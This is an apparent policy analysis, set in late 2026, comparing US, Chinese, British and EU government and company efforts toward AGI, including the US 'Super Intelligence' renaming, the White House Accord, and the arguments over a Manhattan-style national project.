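Anyone searching American documents for a superintelligence programme will now find dozens of apparent ones. The renaming order of 29 September 2026 applies to letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set.

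Older laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The science adviser had 60 days, ending in late November, to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. If Congress adopts a narrower definition, “super intelligence” could mean different things in documents written a year apart.

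Agencies have applied the order unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the State Department calls Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence. Trump has called people who use the old term "the enemy". Industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used the word when he warned of a system "1000x smarter" than people in every field.

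Only capital letters and a space distinguish the two meanings, and Chinese has neither capitals nor spaces between words. An analyst in Beijing who reads a translated headline about a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence could easily mistake it for a crash programme to build superintelligence. An American official who wants to know how a rival sees the United States should allow for that mistake. Anyone checking what an American "Super Intelligence" project is should ignore the name and look at what it funds.

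### The Accord and the task force

On the day of the renaming, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord is a one-page safety pledge that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Microsoft, which has its own AGI effort, did not sign.

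The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the president's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then promised. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. According to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways".

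A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The government also hasn't gained the power to stop a training run. If auditors get good access and share their findings, the Accord could still help officials learn how capable unreleased models are, which they now have to take largely on trust. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

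The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, advises on policy, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that date, the deadline is in mid-February 2027. Its first decision was to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. These are the tasks of an advisory committee, not of a project to build AI. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) described its brief as covering AI's opportunities as well as its risks.

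### The four-part test applied

| | Aim | Resources | Who directs the work | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Faster scientific discovery | Over $5 billion pledged, plus national-laboratory computers | Energy Department and the science adviser | Order and awards public |
| Defence and intelligence contracts | AI tools for national security | Up to $800 million in the 2025 contracts | Agencies choose the uses; companies develop the models | Ceilings public, many uses secret |
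| Accord on "Super Intelligence" | Safer models at six companies | The companies' own staff and auditors | The companies | Promises and deadlines public |
| Task force | Advice on policy | Officials' time and commissioned reports | Director of national intelligence | Leaders and first tasks public |

None of the four is an AGI programme, because none has AGI as its stated or evident aim. The Genesis Mission comes closest, since it has a large budget, government computers and a single department in charge. It would start to look like an AGI programme if the Energy Department trained its own large general-purpose model on far more chips than science projects need.

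### What the commission proposed in 2024

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on competition with China and has a reputation for hawkish proposals. In its November 2024 *Recommendations*, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year.

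The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This standard is far higher than the one today's models arguably meet, and it overlaps with superintelligence. A programme with this goal would not achieve it by building a chatbot that matched the average office worker.

The commission named two powers the project would need. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would fund them. The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which orders American suppliers must fill first. A supplier with too few chips or transformers would have to serve the AGI project ahead of its ordinary customers. The plan was less like the original Manhattan Project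 than its label suggests, because private companies would still have built the AI.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said energy was a serious bottleneck for training large models and offered faster permits for data centres as a more modest example of how government and industry might work together, ThePrint reported. OpenAI had asked for more public funding for AI only a week earlier. The proposal suited the companies that would win the contracts, which is a reason to examine the case for it carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

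Commission members Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken were still discussing the plan with Axios (2025) the following February. The commission's emphasis then shifted. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins by recommending a new body to enforce export controls and sanctions. The defence press that year paid attention to the commission's quantum technology proposal, which Breaking Defense covered in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working paper published in March, still used the 2024 definition of AGI, but it focused on how China could gain from open models and factory data even without the best chips.

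Schriver and Kuiken now lead the commission as chair and vice chair. The main AI chapter of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, from chips to model weights. The report makes 30 recommendations, with AI, chips and data security among its main themes, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). A national AGI project no longer leads the agenda, but that doesn't mean the commission has formally withdrawn the proposal. An official citing the commission's current position would need to check the full list of recommendations before concluding that the commission has dropped the idea.

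Government stakes in AI companies, an idea discussed in Washington in 2026, would be a milder step and need not bring control. When the government agreed to take roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would give taxpayers some of the profits, but it would not turn either company into a state AGI programme. A stake that included a veto over training runs or a right to inspect internal models would bring the company closer to one.

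### The case for a central project

Security is the best argument for putting AGI work in a single project. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had advised the State Department on AI risk, examined what a secured national project would require. They concluded that the leading data centres were open to Chinese theft and sabotage, partly because many vital components come from China. One attack they described would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for months. They also warned that protection against a hostile state is hard to add to a finished building, so a government that waited might end up with many data centres it could not use.

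If they are right, a lead over China gives little advantage while China can steal the model. But this supports strict security, which a government could demand of private laboratories by law or contract, as it already does of weapons makers. A single project would make the rules easier to enforce, but it would also put the best models, researchers and research secrets in one place for a spy to target.

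A second argument is scale. The median estimates for the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A project that took all of them would have had about 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest. OpenAI's own compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would have given a one-time gain equal to roughly eleven months of that growth. It would also have meant shutting down the commercial services that pay for much of the expansion. A merged project could save money by not running the same experiment five times, though it might also settle too early on one approach.

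Public money adds less than it would have a few years ago. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, according to *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025). A programme of that size could outspend any one laboratory on compute, but it would equal only about a sixth of the American AI investment that Goldman Sachs estimates for 2026. The priority access to scarce chips and electricity that the commission proposed might help more than a large appropriation.

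Safety is another argument for merging the American laboratories. A merger would leave fewer teams in the race, which lowers the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and would let a single management slow down without losing customers to a domestic competitor. But the Chinese teams would remain, and a national project founded on "racing" might make each side more hostile to the other's success, which raises the danger in the same model.

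### The Apollo alternative and other objections

Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, favour a large national effort modelled on the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. They argue that the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with one product, whereas AI is useful in thousands of ways. They expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain more than the country that invents it first. Their programme would be public and civilian. It would help small businesses adopt AI, pay for research approaches that companies neglect, build power stations, and fund work on safety and security.

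This argument is persuasive if AGI spreads through the economy like electricity. It is less persuasive if there is an intelligence explosion, because a lead of a few months could then become very large before most businesses had adopted the technology. Chessen and Martell dismiss the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would by itself give one country a decisive advantage. But whether AGI would do this is close to the point in dispute, and their article gives little argument against a very fast takeoff. The choice between an Apollo-style and a Manhattan-style project depends partly on how quickly AI can improve AI, though there is a good case for spreading useful tools either way.

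Chessen and Martell also worry that the public would distrust a secret AGI project, as it did nuclear power. They blame nuclear power's slow growth in the United States on its association with weapons and on fear of radiation, despite very few deaths. The comparison has some merit, but nuclear plants also became extremely expensive to build, and AI companies have reached more than a billion users without first winning broad trust. Secrecy might harm oversight more than adoption, because outside researchers could no longer test the best models or publish their findings.

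The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. A centralised project would give a few officials control of an unusually far-reaching technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, but accepts the comparison about concentrated power as useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies make, almost alone, decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Both arrangements trouble many Americans, and some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

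A national project would not solve this problem by itself, because it might move the decisions from several chief executives to one president. Several companies at least compete with one another, and courts, customers and regulators can restrain each of them. A public project could do better if Congress controlled its budget, independent inspectors could see its models, and no single official could decide how to use them. The commission's two proposed powers cover contracts and supplies, and include none of these checks.

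Finally, if the United States declared a race to AGI, it might provoke China into racing too. Chessen and Martell think the United States might not win, because winning would depend on power stations and data centres, which China builds very quickly. Export controls give the United States an advantage in chips, but China can compensate with larger numbers of older chips and more efficient software. Supporters of a central project can reply that China is already racing. That would weaken the objection if true, but the claim needs evidence about China's programmes.

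### When a crash programme could work

All of these arguments assume that a crash programme would bring AGI sooner. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas explain when that would be true. Early in a field's development, they argue, nobody knows which ideas will work, so government spending cannot guarantee success by a set date. Later, the theory may be good enough to show a clear route to the goal. The remaining work is then mostly engineering, and a huge effort could greatly shorten the wait. They call this later period the "runway".

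When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, physicists had already discovered fission, and a British committee had concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. The project still met serious scientific surprises, but its largest expense was factories for enriching uranium and producing plutonium. By contrast, the American "war on cancer" that began in 1971 could not produce a general cure, because researchers did not understand the disease well enough. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 likewise funded work on machine intelligence before the field had a reliable way to build it.

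AI in December 2026 has some features of a runway. For years, more compute has produced better models. Agents now do part of the research, and OpenAI has set a date for automating much more of it. If the remaining obstacles are chips, electricity and more of the same kind of engineering, then Levin and Maas's condition holds. But agents still need human help on long tasks, and fixing some of their weaknesses may require new ideas. Nobody can yet show that current methods are enough to reach AGI as the commission defined it.

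Methods for controlling such systems are less developed, as OpenAI's admission about recursive self-improvement suggests. A crash programme that sped up capability but not control could make matters worse. A programme devoted to control might be valuable, but it would be more like a broad research effort than a race to build a known design.

Even if the condition holds for capability, that does not mean the government should build AGI itself. When the government built the atomic bomb, no private industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Today companies already provide most of the speed that a crash programme would offer, so the better reasons for a national project are security and the power to stop development. The government could get much of both through binding security rules, inspections and legal authority over dangerous training runs, without taking over the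 research.

Levin and Maas warn that governments may quickly lose interest in openness and cooperation once they believe that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could produce AGI, whether or not the belief is correct. American officials have encouraged that belief abroad without running such a project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and in November the president compared a science programme to the original Manhattan Project.

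## China's state institutes and AI companies

State institutes and private companies in China both say they aim to build AGI. The institutes have closer ties to the government, but the companies have much more money and make the models that people abroad use. The 2020 survey of AGI projects was soon out of date on China, because an institute devoted to AGI opened in Beijing that same year and several of today's leading companies did not yet exist.

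### The institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the clearest example of a state body whose purpose is AGI. China's science ministry and the Beijing city government back it, and Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to run it. In October 2022 BIGAI began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported plans for BIGAI to have a staff of a thousand. CSET has studied Chinese AGI research more closely than anyone else publishing in English.

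Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, whereas Zhu wants an agent that learns many tasks from little data by exploring its surroundings. The agent would need motives for exploring, so BIGAI's researchers try to build in values from the start. CSET's analysts think these values are also meant to keep the AI in line with the Communist Party's priorities.

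The similarly named Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) dates from 2018. It began with an interest in brain science but also built Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. BAAI predicted that "world models", which forecast how an environment will respond to an action, would emerge in 2026 as the main route to AGI.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences does a much wider range of work. Its Institute of Automation, founded in 1956, develops both large models and AI modelled on the brain. One of the academy's centres coordinates 39 research institutions in brain science and AI, and opened a research park in Shanghai with a budget of $1.5 billion. Some of the park's research uses cloned monkeys, so not all of the budget should be counted as spending on AGI.

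Shanghai also has newer laboratories. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, expects physical interaction with the world to be the last stage on the way to AGI. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute is closer to the American idea of AI that improves AI. In September 2025 it described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days, but that count gives little indication of whether any of them was a big improvement.

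### The Wuhan projects

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects that aim to develop AGI by using AI in the inland city of Wuhan. The Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced the first in May 2021. It supplies AI to the city's factories, laboratories and businesses, and its main model, Zidong Taichu, has a claimed 100 billion parameters. Peking University leads the second project, which began in November 2022 with Zhu as chief scientist.

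The second group has built a "large-scale social simulator". It combines data about individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual city, in which software agents with their own needs and values stand in for residents. Officials can test a policy on the virtual city before trying it on the real one. A BIGAI researcher said in March 2025 that the simulated society contained millions of people. Zhu has listed monitoring population flows among the simulator's uses.

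The developers hope that AI which helps to run a city, and learns from the results, will gradually become more general. Hannas and colleagues call the project potentially far more important than DeepSeek's early work, but they report no experiment in which the AI became more general this way. Even if it doesn't lead to AGI, a tool for managing a city could be very useful to the Chinese state and quite worrying for residents.

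Wuhan also has little computing power. Its AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. An H100 chip provides about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so if the centre's figure uses the same measure, it had the equivalent of about 400 H100s. Even the 30 exaflops forecast for the whole city in 2025 would equal about 30,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of that year. Wuhan is an unlikely place for AGI to appear first, unless Zhu is right that it needs little data and compute.

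### What CSET counted

The figure of 30 Chinese organisations working on general AI, which is often useful but easy to misread, comes from CSET's 2022 report. The report has three lists of ten, covering mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips. The Institute of Automation is on two of the lists, so the real total is 29. The researchers chose organisations for their standing, achievements, publications and declared aims, and did not try to list every one.

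Hannas and colleagues also set a looser standard than AGI, using "general AI" to mean AI that can cope with new situations, whether or not it matches people. Their lists therefore include a Shanghai hospital centre that hoped to treat depression with brain implants, and Bohai University, which was included because of one AGI scholar and his collaborator in the United States. Alibaba is the only one of the six companies that now matter most to appear on the lists. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet, but ByteDance, MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) did.

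In 2023, CSET followed up by testing the claims against published research. The team listed a dozen abilities or technologies that AGI might need, such as memory, perception and commonsense reasoning, then searched Chinese and English databases for papers by scientists in China. After experts removed routine applications, 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 remained. Peking University had 153, the Institute of Automation 152, Tsinghua University 139, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences 104 and BIGAI 39.

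CSET added up these totals and concluded that the five Beijing institutions accounted for 70 percent of the papers. That figure is probably too high, because a joint paper by Peking University and BIGAI would be counted twice. The study also found that 17 of 20 organisations from the 2022 lists had papers in the collection, averaging 25 each, compared with about four for all Chinese institutions. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the team had searched for papers by scientists it already knew from its earlier work.

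The 850 papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists study the problems that stand between current AI and AGI, but much weaker evidence of a coordinated programme, because thousands of scientists can work on memory or reasoning without a common plan. The team discarded thousands of papers on routine applications, so the collection cannot show how much of China's AI research has AGI as its goal. Publications are also a poor guide to what companies are doing, because companies may put their effort into products and large training runs instead of papers.

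### The companies

DeepSeek is the most explicit about pursuing AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, promised investors that it would do so and keep developing open models, and its managers said research would come before short-term revenue, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The company grew out of Liang's hedge fund and first took outside money in June 2026. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put that round at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang provided about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. DeepSeek released its V4 models the same year.

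A second round in the autumn reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. It valued DeepSeek at $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The two rounds total about $23 billion, less than a fifth of what OpenAI raised in 2026.

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also set out a route to AGI shortly before the company listed its shares, when he had a commercial reason to sound ambitious. Z.ai's market value had reached $95 billion by June, according to the South China Morning Post. That autumn the American standards agency NIST judged Z.ai's newest model the best at hacking of any open-weight model released up to then.

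Alibaba, which funds its AI largely from online shopping and cloud computing, aims to go beyond AGI. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI to improve itself by acting in the physical world until it surpasses people. In early 2026 the company launched RynnBrain, a model meant as a brain for robots. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, regards world models as one path to AGI and has sharply increased its planned spending on data centres.

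MiniMax and Moonshot are harder to classify. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, says AGI must work with images and sound as well as text, but many people in Chinese AI regard the company as purely commercial. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a survey of such statements, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab quotes no AGI goal from Moonshot but notes that it is investing heavily in coding agents. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released in mid-2026, quickly climbed the international rankings, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026).

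Many specialists in China think that only DeepSeek, and perhaps Z.ai, is really pursuing AGI. It can be hard to tell from a company's statements. CSET reported in 2022 that Huawei's investment plan assumed general AI by 2030 and superintelligence afterwards, but its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has since argued that China's task is to put AI to practical use. For most of these companies, what they build and how much they spend on it are better evidence of their aims than their executives' statements about AGI.

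### How state support reaches the companies

Private investors and the companies' own profits pay for much of Chinese AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that AI infrastructure spending will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), about a sixth of the American level. The companies rely heavily on share sales and bank loans. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together generated 170 billion yuan of free cash in 2025, but spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of 2026. State support may matter more as their own cash runs out.

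Investment funds are the most visible channel. In DeepSeek's first round, ordinary investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang controls, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over $7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. China's national AI investment fund, the only exception, invested about $150 million directly and kept its voting rights, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. That was 2 percent of the money raised and bought perhaps 0.3 percent of the company, so the fund cannot outvote Liang. But Liang refused voting rights to Tencent, which invested about ten times as much.

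State-owned companies also hold shares in DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the second funding round, which amounts to a stake of roughly 1.3 percent, and China Telecom took part too. The government may also have influence through bank loans, since it controls the largest Chinese banks.

Local governments can also sell companies computing time below the market price through public centres like the one in Wuhan, which was serving about 300 companies by September 2024. Government procurement supports companies without giving the state a share in them, and it creates demand for products that private customers might not buy yet. In 2025, for example, the Beijing city government planned to deploy some 10,000 robots by 2027.

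Party oversight limits companies as much as it helps them. Rules from 2023 require companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment that includes checks on political content. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. Officials therefore have ways to delay a product or block a decision. There is much less public evidence that they choose what the companies' researchers work on.

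In their committees' joint report of November 2026, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from "state investment funds, state-owned shareholders, and subsidized compute", and that these developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The report includes an annex on state support.

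The committees are a party to this dispute. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, already described Chinese models as a security risk when they announced the inquiry in April in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The committees also recommend building an American alternative. The public record of DeepSeek's investors supports the committees' claims about investment funds and state-owned shareholders, but it does not show that the state pays for most of the losses. Fierce competition between Chinese developers may also explain some of the low prices. Rhodium Group expects even more aggressive state investment to go mainly to chips rather than to the leading laboratories.

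The Chinese state can certainly restrain a company, and the chairmen cite reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to the best models. But this power doesn't mean that the state runs the company's research. An official who treats DeepSeek as a government laboratory will probably overestimate how well the state can coordinate it with its competitors.

### The embodied route to AGI

Many Chinese scientists think AGI will come from machines that learn by acting in the world, an approach known as embodied AI. Zhang Peng of Z.ai says developers first build a system that handles language, images and physical situations, including a world model that predicts what will happen next. They then put the system in a robot. Each time the robot acts, the result is used to train the model before the next attempt.

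The argument for this route is that language models are limited because they learn about the world mainly from what people have written. A robot that drops a cup gets information about weight and grip that may not be in any text. Robots can collect a practically unlimited amount of such information, and what one robot learns can be copied to all the others. Tsinghua's Zhang Bo, who pioneered the field in China in the 1980s, considers interaction with the physical world the final stage in reaching AGI.

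American laboratories put more hope in automating software research, which can go on entirely inside data centres. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once. Experiments with robots are slower because each attempt takes real time, and robots cost money and break. Training in simulation is faster, but it is hard to tell how well the skills carry over to real rooms and factories. An intelligence explosion that depended on robots would therefore probably unfold more slowly than one that needed only software.

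China has practical reasons to prefer robots, since it has an enormous manufacturing industry and fewer advanced chips than the United States. Qian therefore suspects that the theory of intelligence and the shortage of compute have reinforced each other. This doesn't make the theory wrong, and American companies with plenty of chips also have a reason to believe that chips matter most.

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, document the spread of embodied AI. Beijing and Shanghai set up robot centres in 2023 that gained national status a year later, and one Beijing district has 297 companies in the field. But they found only a modest volume of research. Tsinghua, the most prolific institution, had 43 papers from January 2022 to September 2025, and the state-owned telephone company China Unicom was the only company among the top 25.

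Government money for robots is poor evidence of an AGI programme. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists economic growth and military strength among the benefits policymakers see in embodied AI, but lists AGI only as a possible benefit. China's workforce is also shrinking, which is enough reason on its own to want robots. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and that much of the research may just produce better robots.

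Chinese companies are also pursuing software research. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and Z.ai and Moonshot are working hard on coding agents. These companies rarely describe the work as recursive self-improvement. Anyone who searched only for that phrase, or only for robots, would miss the Chinese efforts most similar to OpenAI's.

### The four-part test applied

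| | Aim | Resources | Who directs the work | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGAI | AGI, explicitly | Planned staff of 1,000; compute unclear | Zhu, under the science ministry and the city of Beijing | Publishes papers |
| Institute of Automation | General and brain-inspired AI | Shares Wuhan's 400-petaflop centre | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Publishes many papers |
| DeepSeek | AGI, explicitly | About $23 billion raised in 2026 | Liang; the state fund has a small vote | Open models; private accounts |
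| Z.ai | AGI, explicitly | Market value of $95 billion in June 2026 | Management and board | Open models; public accounts |
| Alibaba | AI that surpasses people | Large cloud business and its own chips | Management and board | Many open models; public accounts |
| ByteDance | AGI among other aims | Very large, but private | Management; a state-backed investor has a seat at a subsidiary | Private accounts |
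| MiniMax | AGI mentioned, products first | Listed in Hong Kong | Management and board | Public accounts |
| Moonshot | Unclear; strong general models | Private investors | Management | Open models; private accounts |

BIGAI qualifies as a state AGI programme, though nothing suggests that it has as much compute as a leading company. DeepSeek and Z.ai qualify as company programmes, and Alibaba and ByteDance probably do. MiniMax and Moonshot are borderline cases based on their stated aims, but their technical work is similar enough to that of the other companies that a government should watch them too.

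China has no visible single national project to build AGI. The state institutes form two main groups, one around the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the other around BIGAI, Peking University and Tsinghua, with different ideas about how to reach AGI. The companies hire researchers and raise money independently, and they compete for customers. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism", which describes this mixture of competition and state influence better than any comparison with the Manhattan Project.

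Public information cannot rule out a covert programme, but a merger of the known efforts would be hard to hide. Signs of a merger might include DeepSeek no longer releasing models, well-known researchers from rival companies moving to one institute, or the state moving chips from commercial services to a single team. Any one of these could have another explanation, but several within a few months would be a good reason to reconsider whether China had started a national project.

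## Government programmes in other countries

Many other governments fund AI, but few name AGI as a goal, and none has announced an AGI programme on the scale of the leading companies' programmes. Most want "sovereign AI", which is much easier to achieve.

### What sovereign AI is for

Sovereign AI is AI that a state can keep using on its own terms, whatever a foreign government or company decides. It depends on electricity, data centres, chips, models, data and skilled staff. Almost no state controls all of these, so governments use the term to mean different things. A domestic data centre gives limited protection if an American company owns it, because the company is subject to American law. Running an open-weight model on domestic machines gives more protection, because the developer cannot withdraw the model.

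*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, traces the demand to a fear that relying on others for AI has become dangerous in a more hostile world. The fear has some basis. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Biden administration's AI export rules, since revoked, capped chip exports to most of the EU's 27 members.

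A state that fears losing access to AI does not need to develop AGI first. Its hospitals and tax offices need a good enough model that nobody can switch off, and an open-weight model some months behind the best will often do. Bego divides the AI race into reaching the frontier, spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it. Smaller countries have a much better chance in the last two, which cost less.

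This reasoning is sound if AI improves steadily, but in an intelligence explosion a model a few months behind might be useless for defending a network against the best one. Bego leaves AGI out of the analysis and assumes fairly stable progress, so the paper's optimistic conclusions about smaller countries don't apply to an intelligence explosion.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's main policy document is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which has 50 actions. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update counted 38 of them as met. The update's stated ambition is for Britain to be the fastest country in the G7 to adopt AI. The forewords by the prime minister and the technology secretary mention neither AGI nor superintelligence.

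The UK government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. An infographic it published with the update gives the starting point as 21 exaflops and the target as 420. These figures appear to use low-precision arithmetic, so converting them at the one petaflop per H100 used for Wuhan would overstate British capacity about fourfold. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that provides most of the 21 exaflops, has 5,448 chips roughly equivalent to H100s. At that ratio of chips to exaflops, the 2030 target is equivalent to about 110,000 H100s, or 6 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

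The UK's Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, has £500 million, or about $675 million at the time. OpenAI would spend that much on compute in five days at its planned rate for 2026. The fund works as a venture capital investor, unlike the Alvey Programme, the government's big computing research effort of the 1980s. The fund says it typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a start-up and can add up to a million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, so a million would keep about 114 chips busy for a year.

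One of the fund's five priorities is new kinds of foundation model, but it looks for approaches that "don't require hyperscaler budgets". It also states that Britain "does not need to build every model" and can instead set the conditions under which people trust models. Its investment in Ineffable Intelligence is closer to AGI research. The company, founded by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, is developing AI that learns for itself instead of imitating human data, though the state is only a minority backer. Other investments have little to do with AGI. In November 2026 the Cabinet Office announced a stake in Fractile, which designs AI chips (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026), and twelve days later it announced one in Agon, a defence company.

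HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £60 million to the fund in October and presented the wider package as a way to reduce dependence on other countries. The same package includes a biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. British ministers evidently want more independence, not complete independence. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said of data centres in January, "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

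Britain is better placed to understand AGI programmes run by others than to run its own. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading American models. The institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review and another £120 million in October 2026. Google DeepMind is based in London, and although Alphabet directs its work, British law applies to its staff and offices there. This may give the government more influence over AGI than the Sovereign AI Fund does.

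### The European Union

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission wrote that the next generation of models may bring AGI nearer. The same year, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Both statements are forecasts, and neither commits the EU to building AGI.

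The EU's largest project is a set of "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. In July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid for seven of them. It offered €10 billion ($11.4 billion) and hoped for €20 billion more from private investors, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. The full €30 billion, spread over several years, is about two-thirds of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

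Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion of that money was committed and that the chips would be American. The Commission wants the sites to be running by mid-2028, according to Andrei Stan (2026) in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*. The gigafactories are also infrastructure for many users, and renting chips to carmakers, universities and start-ups does not make a site an AGI programme.

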